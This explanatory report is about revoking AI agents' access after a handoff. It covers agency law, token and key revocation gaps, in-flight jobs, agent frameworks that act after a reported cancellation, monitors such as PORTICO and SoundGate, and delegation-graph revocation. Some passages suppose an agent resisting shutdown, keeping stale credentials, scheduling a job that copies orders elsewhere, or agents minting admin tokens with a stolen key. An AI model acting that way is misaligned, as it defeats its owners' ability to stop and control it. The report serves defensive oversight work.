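In ordinary agency law, a person who has authorized someone to act for them can revoke that authority without the other party's agreement. Blycha and colleagues argue that revoking an AI agent's authority likewise need not depend on the agent's cooperation. This matters because shutting an agent down may be costly, and the agent may resist.

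One proposal for putting a legal revocation into effect is a register that ties each agent's entry to a responsible person or company. The agent's credentials would derive from that entry. When the owner revoked the entry, the other participating organizations would receive a message, and their software would refuse the agent's requests. An unregistered copy of the agent would have no valid credential of its own, but a copy that presented the original's credential could still succeed until the message arrived. The system would record when the agent was legally revoked and when it actually stopped, so that the owner could measure the gap.

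The scheme doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it depends on everyone else checking the register. A server that accepted an old root password without checking it there would still let the agent in. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they list testing among the open questions.

These proposals for agents are not binding, since the SCIM extension is a draft and the protocol and the register are only suggestions. The law of agency is binding, and one of its rules could surprise a new owner. Blycha and colleagues say that an owner who has presented an AI agent as authorized remains bound to outsiders who deal with it in good faith, until they have notice that its authority has ended. They cite an 1879 English case in which a man had to honor his agent's dealings with a trader because the trader did not know that the man's insanity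 had ended the agent's authority.

It is less certain how readily courts will apply this rule to software. If they do, the shopkeeper should change the passwords and also tell the shop's suppliers about the handoff. An agent can place an order in the shop's name without access to its systems, and a wholesaler who had not been told about the handoff might be entitled to payment.

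## Why can access survive the revocation of a credential?

Telling the shop's suppliers about the handoff prevents problems with orders, but the agent's keys and tokens keep working until each service rejects them. The shopkeeper might revoke the agent's key for the order database at 12:00 and consider the job done.

| What the agent has | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| API key for the order database | 12:00, or a few minutes later |
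| Token for the order database, issued at 11:50 with a 60-minute life, which the database checks without asking the issuer | 12:50 |
| API key for the payment company | When the shopkeeper revokes it too |
| Signing key | When every service stops trusting it |

The token will have expired by the next morning, but the payment and signing keys will still work because neither has an expiry date.

### Copies of one secret

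Deleting the payment API key from the agent's notes isn't enough, because any other copies will keep working until the shopkeeper revokes the key.

There are usually other copies of a credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analyzes data that an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 collected from 6,943 computers. The data contained 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, or about nine copies of each on average. About 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian records happen entirely outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets. The company also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

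Copies also make owners reluctant to revoke a credential. If some forgotten program relies on a copy of the payment key, revoking the key breaks that program, and the shop may stop taking payments. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets in place because revoking them risks outages.

### Tokens that services check by themselves

Many services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. An authorization server gives the program an access token to present with each request. It may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

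*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. In the first, the token is only a reference number, so the service has to look up its permissions on the authorization server. Once that server revokes the token, the next request fails. In the second, the token itself contains the permissions and expiry time, with a digital signature to show that they are genuine. The service can check this kind of token without contacting the authorization server, which is faster, but it can then keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

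The 11:50 token in the example is self-contained. Such a token, issued at time *t* with lifetime *L*, works until *t* + *L* unless the issuer has another way to tell the service that access has been revoked. If the agent obtained the token just before the revocation, it can therefore keep working for almost all of *L* afterward. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, describes the same gap in Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, where a person's access could continue for up to an hour after a company disabled their account.

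### Credentials made from other credentials

A program can often use one credential to obtain another, and revoking the first does not always cancel the second. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a server that revokes a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same authorization, if it can. A server that revokes an access token may also cancel the refresh token, but doesn't have to. If the agent in the example still had its refresh token, it could replace the 11:50 token as soon as that token expired, and the shopkeeper would be wrong to think that access ended at 12:50.

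Amazon's cloud business, AWS, issues temporary credentials that last from 15 minutes to 36 hours. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, these credentials stay valid until they expire. AWS gives the example of a departing employee who logged in through an outside identity provider and still has a session that can last up to 12 hours. A 12-hour credential that the shop's agent obtained at 11:50 would be valid until 23:50.

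The owner doesn't have to wait that long, because AWS checks a credential's permissions each time someone uses it. If the owner removes all the permissions, the credential remains valid but requests made with it fail, usually after a few minutes' delay. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can also refuse every temporary credential issued before a chosen time. This is useful after a handoff because it covers temporary credentials the owner doesn't know about. It doesn't affect requests signed with long-term keys, so the owner still has to find those keys.

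Revoking the original credential may also leave access that the agent delegated to a helper, or a job that a service accepted before noon.

### Cached decisions and delays

A service that does check a credential with its issuer may save the answer to avoid checking again. Until it discards the saved answer, it can admit an agent whose access has ended. Large cloud providers also keep access rules on many computers, and a change takes time to reach them all. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change usually takes two minutes to take effect but can take seven minutes or longer.

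Delays like these normally end on their own. A revocation that stops partway is worse. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that decide whether to pass an agent's requests on to a tool. Each gateway kept its own copy of the agent's authority. A login server sent every revocation to two receivers, each of which was meant to update four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers had cut the second receiver's connection to its gateways.

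Those four gateways admitted all 112 requests they received, and each request changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every request. The share admitted, just under 50% of the 225 requests sent to all eight gateways, follows from cutting off half the gateways. Liu and colleagues caution that it is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in real systems.

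They also tried it with a working AI agent on ten file and database tasks, ending its access after its first request. In the runs where the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. In the runs where it didn't, 344 requests went through and 145 of them changed something. The agent used a small, old model and completed only 4 of 60 runs successfully, but that matters little here because the test was whether the gateways would stop an agent that kept trying.

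Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores the message.
5. Every gateway confirms that it now refuses the agent.
6. No request from the agent has any effect during a set period afterward.

A control panel could report success after any of the first four stages. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence from those stages can never be enough, because it would be the same whether or not the gateways had updated. In the experiment, the login server correctly recorded that it had delivered its message.

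### Keys that make new credentials

Revoking every token the agent has made with the shop's signing key accomplishes little if the agent can make another, as agents did with a stolen key in July 2026. Services check a self-contained token's signature with a public key, and they accept anything signed with the old signing key until they stop trusting the matching public key.

Suppose the shopkeeper creates a new signing key at 12:00 and uses it for all new logins. If the order database still trusts the old key, it will accept a token that the agent signs with that key at 14:00. Short token lifetimes don't help, because the agent chooses the expiry time of any token it signs.

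Withdrawing trust from the old key also invalidates every genuine token signed with it, so the shop's customers and staff all have to log in again. An operator might accept both the old and new keys for a day or two to avoid this, but the agent's copy of the old key would also work during that time.

### Credentials that companies missed

In October 2023, an intruder breached Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them. It missed one token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because staff mistakenly believed those four were unused.

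Cloudflare's belief that the credentials were unused was a poor reason not to revoke them. Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, and if the credential is in use after all, the owner finds out when a program stops working. Cloudflare instead discovered its mistake when an intruder got in.

The intruder began trying the credentials on November 14, 27 days after the Okta breach, and reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. On November 16, the intruder created an ordinary-looking user account to keep access if Cloudflare removed the stolen one. On November 22, the intruder also installed a remote-control tool on the server.

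Rotating four credentials before November 14 would have kept an intruder out of Cloudflare's systems, but by November 23 the intruder had other ways in. Cloudflare's security team received an alert at 16:00 that day, then deactivated the stolen service account at 16:35 and the intruder's own account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after the team deactivated the stolen account. The team removed the intruder's remote-control tool at 11:59.

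The clean-up was far larger than the original task. Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also replaced equipment in a Brazilian data center that the intruder had tried and failed to enter, although the manufacturers had inspected it and found nothing. CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

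The Internet Archive, a digital library, had a similar failure in October 2024. Abrams (2024) reported in *Internet Archive breached again through stolen access tokens* that an intruder had used the Archive's account with Zendesk, a customer-support service, to reply to people who had once asked the Archive to remove material. The Archive had by then received repeated warnings about stolen tokens. The intruder complained in the message that the Archive had known of the breach for weeks and still not rotated many of the exposed keys.

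The intruder also claimed in the message that the Zendesk token could open more than 800,000 support tickets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach*. The number may be exaggerated, but the emails are good evidence that the token still worked.

GitGuardian's figures suggest that many owners never revoke a leaked secret. The company retested secrets that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. About one in twelve of those still working in 2025 stopped working during the following year. Of the secrets leaked in 2025, 77% still worked, so owners who revoke a secret seem to do it early in most cases.

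GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. It acknowledges that a working secret isn't necessarily dangerous, and some of these may belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing. But if a secret published in 2022 still works in 2026, anyone could have copied it in the years between.

Coding agents may be adding to the number of leaked secrets. Among code changes that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian points out that people still decide what to publish, and the figures don't show whether the same developers would have leaked fewer secrets without the agent.

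### What the revocation standards leave open

The 2013 OAuth standard lets a program report that it no longer needs a token. It requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. The server checks that the token belongs to the program making the request. This suits an agent that willingly gives up its tokens, but the shopkeeper can't use it to cancel the agent's tokens without having the agent's identity with that server. Otherwise, the shopkeeper would need some other control, if the service offers one.

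The server's reply is also weak evidence. The server reports success both when it has revoked the token and when the token it received was never valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the token doesn't work in either case. That is sensible for a program discarding its own tokens, but a success message doesn't prove to a new owner that the agent gave up anything.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that an outside party, such as a company's login provider, could send to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. Nobody would need a list of the tokens. The server would have to revoke every refresh token and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. Revoking access tokens would be optional, because a server that keeps no record of its self-contained tokens may have no practical way to cancel them.

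Under this proposal, a success reply means that revocation has begun. Servers could optionally send a second message when it was complete. The request names a user, so if an agent works under the shopkeeper's own identity, cancelling its tokens would also log the shopkeeper out of everything. The proposal was Parecki's individual draft, which expired in August 2026, and it has no official standing.

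With shared security signals, the issuer tells services about a change instead of waiting for them to ask. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications for these signals and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies already using them. One of the three, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes to a session that is already open, such as a revocation. A further document is meant to ensure that different companies' versions of CAEP work together. It was still unfinished in September 2026, when the OpenID Foundation announced in its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) that the working group would revise it and restart the review.

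Microsoft already uses this approach for some of its products. *Continuous access evaluation* states that services usually respond to a disabled account almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. The 11:50 token would then stop working by 12:15 instead of 12:50. The first services covered were email, Teams and SharePoint. Guest accounts are not covered, which could matter in a handoff if the agent's operator was an outside contractor with a guest login.

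Signals only help if they arrive and the service acts on them. Liu and colleagues' login server was sending signals of this kind when half the gateways failed to update. They found that a service could also request its messages, but this didn't repair the failure because the login server no longer listed a message as waiting once the service had acknowledged it.

### Short lives and borrowed credentials

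If access tokens lasted five minutes instead of 60, a token issued at 11:50 would expire at 11:55, before the shopkeeper had done anything. But Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

Microsoft now lets tokens last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual one, in sessions that support shared signals, because it relies on the signal to end access sooner. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security. But if a signal went missing, a 28-hour token would presumably leave the owner much worse off than a one-hour token.

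Short-lived credentials also leave the owner to revoke whatever renews them.

It may be better if the agent never has the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that keep credentials with an intermediary. In MiniScope, the intermediary makes requests on the agent's behalf during a session without revealing a reusable credential to it. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out that operation.

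With an intermediary, the shop's agent would never see the payment key, so its notes would contain no forgotten copy. At 12:00 the shopkeeper could tell the intermediary to stop serving the agent, and the key could stay in use. The shopkeeper would be much less reluctant to revoke the agent's access, because doing so wouldn't interrupt payments.

The protection depends on every request going through the intermediary. An agent that sets up a new service often creates the first keys itself, and the service typically displays a new key to whoever asked for it, so the agent sees the key unless the intermediary captures it first. The intermediary can also be out of date. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gateways stood between the agent and its tools, and half of them kept admitting the agent.

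## What can still happen after an agent has been stopped?

Suppose that at 12:00 every service starts rejecting the agent's credentials and the agent's operator ends its process. The shop's nightly job still runs at 02:00, because the agent set it up weeks ago in the cloud provider's scheduler, which starts the job whether or not the agent exists. The job also has its own credential, so rejecting the agent's credentials doesn't block it. If the agent set the job up to send a second copy of the orders somewhere else, that copy is sent too.

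Ending a process stops one running program. It doesn't affect in-flight work, meaning the jobs, messages and requests that other systems have already accepted. The shop might have several kinds of in-flight work at noon.

| In-flight work | Where it waits | What happens if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly order backup | The cloud provider's scheduler | It runs at 02:00 and every night after that |
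| 40 emails to customers | The email service's queue | They go out over the next few minutes |
| A refund | The payment company | The customer receives the money in a few days |
| A callback, which is a request to send news to a given web address | The payment company's settings | Details of each new payment go to the address the agent chose |
| A reservation of stock | A supplier | It lapses, or becomes a purchase, on the agreed date |

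The shopkeeper wants some of this to go ahead, because the customer is owed the refund and the shop needs its backup. So the shopkeeper has to find each item and decide whether to keep, change or stop it.

How much the shopkeeper can stop depends on when they act. Deleting the nightly job from the schedule at 18:00 prevents the 02:00 run. At 02:10, with the job half finished, deleting it from the schedule prevents only the next night's run. Revoking the job's database credential keeps it from reading more orders once the database stops accepting the credential, but the job can still send the orders it has already read. Ending the job stops the transfer, but half the orders are already at the other address. After the job has finished, the shopkeeper can't bring the copy back.

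### Asking another system to stop

When the work is on someone else's computers, the owner can only ask for it to stop. According to the documentation for the defense company Anduril's task-management software, a cancellation takes effect immediately if the software has not yet sent the task to the agent that will carry it out. After that, the software forwards the cancellation to the agent, which determines whether the task can still be cancelled.

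Two widely used protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) work in much the same way. MCP connects an agent to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026. For an ordinary request, such as a database lookup, MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that the server (the program offering the tool) stop work and send no reply, so the agent gets no confirmation when a cancellation succeeds. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished or cannot cancel it. If a reply arrives anyway, the agent's software should ignore it, even though it might show that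 the work went ahead.

Killing an agent while it is using a tool over the web breaks the connection, which the server must treat as a cancellation. Whether the tool then stops depends on how its developer wrote it. Model Context Protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language never forces a tool to stop, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether it has been cancelled.

Longer jobs, such as converting a video, can use a Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension called Tasks. The server returns a task ID right away and works in the background while the agent checks back for the result. An agent can resume checking after a crash, so killing the agent doesn't cancel the task. Someone has to send a separate cancellation request. The server must acknowledge that request, but under MCP's *Tasks*, it "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

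According to Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, the previous version of MCP Tasks returned the task's state in reply to a cancellation. The reply is now empty, so anyone who wants to know the state has to send a second request. In Vaswani's demonstration, the second request showed that the server had marked the task as cancelled, but the specification doesn't require anyone to make that request.

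The new version also removed the command for listing tasks. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, servers often can't tell which caller a task belongs to, so a list could expose one user's tasks to another. But without the list, a new owner can't use the protocol to find out what the agent left running. The owner needs the task IDs, and the agent's saved notes may be the only record of them. On servers that can't link tasks to callers, the ID is also a task's only protection, so an agent that kept the ID could presumably still collect the result.

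A2A is somewhat better for a new owner. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which gives 1.0.0 as the latest version, a request to cancel a task returns the task's updated state, although "success is not guaranteed". A2A also has a command for listing tasks, but it lists only those visible to whoever is logged in, so a shopkeeper with a new login might not see the agent's tasks.

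If an A2A server replies that it found no such task, the reply is ambiguous. The ID may be wrong, the caller may have no access to the task, or the server may have already cancelled the task and deleted the record. In the first two cases, the task might still be running.

In A2A, an agent that gives another agent a long task can also supply a callback, a web address where updates are sent. A2A Protocol requires this setting to last until the task is complete or someone deletes it. Replacing the shop's passwords doesn't change the address, so if the old agent controls it, that agent could keep receiving updates, including partial results.

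### Six frameworks that can report a stop too soon

The agent's own software may also report that a run is over while one of its actions is still under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on six open-source frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. Each test was a very small program without a language model. It started a tool that would write one log entry, then cancelled the run or let a time limit pass. The entry stood for an irreversible action, such as sending an email or taking a payment. Khan checked whether the entry appeared after the framework had reported the stop.

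| Framework | After a cancellation | After a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread, but not if the tool was interruptible | Action landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Same as LangGraph | Action landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Same as LangGraph | No late action from interruptible tools; refuses to set a limit on other tools |
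| CrewAI | Action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread | Action landed first, and the error came late |
| LangGraph.js | Action landed | Action landed |

All six frameworks let an action take effect after a reported cancellation in at least one setup. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The framework stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Three of the five stopped the same tool properly when Khan rewrote it so that the framework could interrupt it. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, did not stop even code written that way. A person pressing a stop button could not tell which kind of tool was running.

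The results for time limits varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's instead. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway.

The OpenAI Agents SDK has the most sensible design for time limits. If a developer sets a limit on a tool that the SDK can't interrupt, the SDK won't create the tool, so the developer finds the problem while writing the program instead of relying on a limit that doesn't work. But this check covers only time limits, and the SDK still let an action take effect after a cancellation.

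Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs going through crashes by recording each step. A step receives a cancellation only when it sends a regular signal that it is still working. In the tests, a step that sent these signals stopped in time, but the same step without them completed its action after the caller had received the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behavior, so a developer who has read it would at least expect the problem.

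These tests show that late actions can happen, and Khan got the same results in at least three separate computing environments. But the tests don't measure how often late actions happen in practice. Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found two clear reports of cancellation failures from other users, one for LangGraph and one for LlamaIndex, but many users would probably never notice a late action.

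Khan considers the damage limited because each failure lets through only the one action that was in progress. But in a handoff, one action can be enough to leave the agent with access. If the agent was creating an administrator account when the shopkeeper cancelled its run, the account could appear a second after the shopkeeper finished listing the accounts to remove.

### A gate outside the framework

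Khan also built SoundGate, a program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything to the outside world, it has to submit the action to the gate, along with the ID of the run it belongs to, and wait for permission. Once someone cancels the run, the gate blocks all further actions with that ID, even if a leftover thread submits one much later. With the gate in place, none of the failures Khan had measured recurred in any of the six frameworks.

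This depends on every action going through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, the tool acts without permission. Khan therefore tested a stricter version with the five Python frameworks, in which the operating system blocked every network connection except the one to the gate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error when it first tries to reach anything else, which is inconvenient but much safer. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared file, need separate restrictions.

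The gate would be useful in the last few seconds before a handoff, but it can't undo an action it has already allowed. If it let a refund through at 11:59, the customer still gets the money. It also wouldn't stop the shop's nightly job, because the cloud provider's scheduler starts that job without going through the gate. Cancelling the run in which the agent scheduled the job blocks only that run's later actions.

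### Access that outlasts its purpose

An owner may want to end one part of an agent's work and let the rest continue. For example, the shopkeeper might keep the agent on for maintenance after it has finished connecting the payment company. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) examines what happens to the access that only the finished part needed. Lingering authority is temporary access that an agent can still use after the subtask that justified it has ended. It resembles residual access, except that the agent is still working.

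Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that checks a coding agent's requests against a written task contract. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can ask for, what is forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to one file of a program and carry it through to a second file. (The timeout here is just a feature of the program.)

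1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the notes have nothing to do with the task.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, which are references that the agent must present to read or edit the file.
4. The agent reads and edits the second file.
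5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
6. The agent tries one of the old handles again, and PORTICO rejects it.

PORTICO accepts the test result in step 5 because it ran the tests itself. The agent can't end or extend a permission by writing that it has finished or needs more time. It may still remember the second file's name, but it can't access the file without a working handle.

To test the effect of cancellation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never cancelled a handle. Both gave the agent the same access at the same points, and both did equally well on the tasks. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old access after the subtask ended, while the other system permitted all 10. In a separate scripted test of six forbidden writes, none went through with PORTICO and all six did without it. Six runs with a live model gave the same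 result.

The samples are small. Even if the ten attempts were independent, they would be compatible with a true rejection rate as low as about 70%. But PORTICO applies a fixed rule, so the test mainly checks whether the software follows that rule, and ten cases are reasonable for that. The comparison is more informative about the other system, because it shows that nothing else in the setup would have stopped the agent from using its old access.

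Removing expired options from the agent's view also helps. In a test on four tasks, Santos-Grueiro showed the agent a wide range of actions without changing which ones it was allowed to carry out. PORTICO still prevented every forbidden action, but the number of attempts it blocked rose from 67 to 84.

PORTICO relies on two main assumptions. The first is that every tool call passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies what the call would do. Typed commands are difficult to identify because a single command can change many files, so PORTICO refuses any command it can't classify unless a person approves it. The second assumption is that the contract is right. If the contract wrongly lets the agent request a file, PORTICO will grant the request. In most of the tests, Santos-Grueiro used the same contract to control the agent and to score it, so a mistake in the contract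 would not have counted as a failure. The tests of reuse after a subtask had ended were scored separately, against files that the monitor never read.

Work already under way is a problem for PORTICO too. In the tests, the agent made one request at a time, so no permitted action was still running when a permission ended. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling several requests at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each action, or an action permitted earlier would go ahead after its permission had ended. Even that check wouldn't stop the shop's nightly job. If the agent scheduled the job with permission at 11:50 and lost that permission at 12:00, it couldn't schedule another, but the first would still run at 02:00.

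## What should be revoked when an agent has delegated to others?

If an agent passed some of its authority to helpers before the handoff, they may keep their permissions after it loses its own. The new owner then has to decide which helpers to stop.

Suppose two people jointly own the shop, and either can let an agent read the order database. Owner A authorizes a coordinator. The coordinator then authorizes a worker, which answers customers' emails, and a reporter, which writes a weekly sales summary. Owner B separately authorizes the worker so that it can look into refunds. Later, Owner A withdraws the coordinator's grant.

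Researchers draw an arrangement like this as a delegation graph, with the owners at the top, the agents below them and an arrow for each grant. This graph has four arrows: from A to the coordinator, from the coordinator to the worker and to the reporter, and from B to the worker. An agent has authority if a path leads to it from an owner. Two paths lead to the worker, and one each to the coordinator and the reporter. Each permission needs its own graph, because B's grant to read orders wouldn't entitle the worker to change prices.

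Owner A could revoke too little by stopping only the coordinator, which would leave the reporter able to read orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, describes helpers in this position as running "invisibly and ungoverned".

Owner A could also revoke too much. A simple cascade removes the coordinator and everything below it, including the worker. Customers' emails then go unanswered, although B still wants the worker to answer them.

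### VERA's rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking only those agents that would have no path from an owner without the withdrawn grant. Let *G* be the graph, *e* the withdrawn grant, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a path connects to an owner. The agents to revoke are:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "leaving out". For the shop, the calculation goes as follows:

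1. Before the withdrawal, reach(*G*) contains the coordinator, the worker and the reporter.
2. Without the arrow from A to the coordinator, the only remaining path runs from B to the worker, so reach(*G* \ {*e*}) contains just the worker.
3. Leaving the worker out of the first set gives the coordinator and the reporter.

| Method | Agents that lose authority | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coordinator alone | Coordinator | Misses the reporter |
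| Simple cascade | Coordinator, worker, reporter | Cuts off the worker |
| Cascade within the shop's own systems, if the reporter runs at another company | Coordinator, worker | Cuts off the worker and misses the reporter |
| VERA's rule | Coordinator, reporter | None |

The rule applies only when one surviving path is enough for the worker to continue. If the owners had agreed that the worker needed approval from both, it should stop as soon as either withdrew. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that such a policy needs a different rule.

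### Older answers from databases

The idea of sparing the worker is 50 years old. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described how IBM's System R handled users who passed on access to a table. When someone revoked a grant, the system in effect traced the recipient's other grants back to the table's creator, and the recipient kept the access if some path avoided the revoker. The system had to trace the whole path because two users could have authorized each other, and each would seem to have a second source. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a similar rule today. According to its *REVOKE* documentation, a user can keep a privilege that other users also granted.

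System R differs from VERA in how it treats the order of grants. Suppose the coordinator authorizes the worker on Monday, the worker authorizes an assistant on Tuesday, and Owner B authorizes the worker on Wednesday. On Thursday, Owner A withdraws the coordinator's grant. System R treats a revoked grant as if it had never existed. The worker would then have had no access to give the assistant on Tuesday, so the assistant loses its access. Under VERA's rule, the assistant keeps its access because a path now runs from Owner B through the worker. Which outcome is better depends on whether Owner B meant to accept the helpers the worker already had.

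In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified the different ways in which databases revoked access. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, explain the three choices in this classification:

- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only the direct recipient. Owner A would take over the coordinator's grants, and the reporter would continue under A. A global revocation also affects the agents further down.
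- **Dominance.** Suppose A had also authorized a deputy, and the deputy had authorized the coordinator too. A weak revocation leaves the deputy's grant in place, so the coordinator keeps its authority. A strong one removes that grant as well, because the deputy's own authority depends on A.
- **Resilience.** A delete removes the grant. A negative revocation leaves it on record and adds a block, which the owner can lift later.

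Two options for each choice make eight schemes. VERA's rule is closest to the one called weak global delete.

The right scheme depends on why the owner is revoking. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini suggest that an employee's grants to colleagues should probably stand if the employee moves to another post, but should be revoked if the employee has abused their rights. A shopkeeper who no longer needs the coordinator but likes the weekly summary might prefer a local revocation. If the coordinator had misbehaved, the shopkeeper might reasonably stop the worker too, despite B's grant. Liu, Yu and Jiang also accept that a stolen key can justify revoking everything an agent has, whoever granted it.

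Resilience matters for residual access because, as Cramer and Casini note, someone else may grant the same access again after a delete. If B had let the worker pass on its authority, the worker could authorize the coordinator the day after A removed it. A block that overrides new grants would prevent this.

Cramer and Casini also found mistakes in the 2001 definitions. For example, suppose an owner authorizes agents B and C directly, and B is about to authorize C as well. If the owner performs a strong global delete of B's rights before B authorizes C, C is unaffected. If B authorizes C first, C loses all its access, including what the owner gave it directly. C's access should not depend on a few seconds' timing, particularly when software makes the grants.

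### How well the rule works in tests

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on workflows they had built in LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's cancellation tests. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 2,000 signed records of one agent delegating to another. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one grantor. They then withdrew 1,960 grants, one at a time, and compared the methods.

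The simple cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had another grantor, and the cascade revoked its access every time. A cascade confined to one organization was right in 49.0% of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have extended to another organization.

The test used VERA's own rule to define the right answers, so VERA's perfect score shows only that the software works. The other methods' failures are more informative, although how often they failed depends on workflows that Liu, Yu and Jiang designed. For evidence from outside those workflows, they extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications and found that 31 contained a part with more than one incoming arrow. This suggests that sharing is common, but the arrows show how a program passes control between its parts, which isn't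 quite the same as granting authority.

The rule also needs a complete graph. VERA requires the grantor's organization to sign every grant, and the recipient's organization to sign a list of every grant the recipient has accepted. Without that list, someone could leave out B's grant and make it look as if the worker had lost access. Another company can check a revocation from these records and a signed list of all authorized agents, without contacting a central service. In the tests, the checking software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers and all 260 proofs that left out a grant. Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second.

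VERA offers no protection if an organization signs contradictory records. It also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so a gateway that never receives a revocation would still admit the agent. It would not find a helper that the coordinator started without recording a grant. The administrator token that agents made with a stolen signing key in July 2026 would not have appeared in any such graph.

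Another approach makes helpers' authority expire automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on a parent agent regularly proving that it is still running. When the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below the parent expire after a limited delay. An owner could then end a forgotten helper's authority by stopping its parent, if the helper had no other kind of credential.

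### Withdrawing several grants at once

In a handoff, the owners may well withdraw many grants together. Suppose A withdraws the coordinator's grant and B withdraws the worker's at the same moment. If the software works out each withdrawal separately from the original graph, it gets the wrong answer:

| Withdrawn grant | Agents to revoke |
|---|---|
| A to coordinator, considered alone | Coordinator, reporter |
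| B to worker, considered alone | None, because the worker still has the coordinator's grant |
| Both together | Coordinator, reporter, worker |

Combining the first two answers leaves the worker running with no owner. To prevent this, the software has to remove both arrows before it looks for remaining paths, or at least update the graph after each removal.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. It missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and as many as five in the worst case. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because they chose sets that withdrew two to four grants to the same shared agent, where the problem is most likely. But a handoff that ends all of an agent's grants is this kind of case.

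### Remembering who authorized whom

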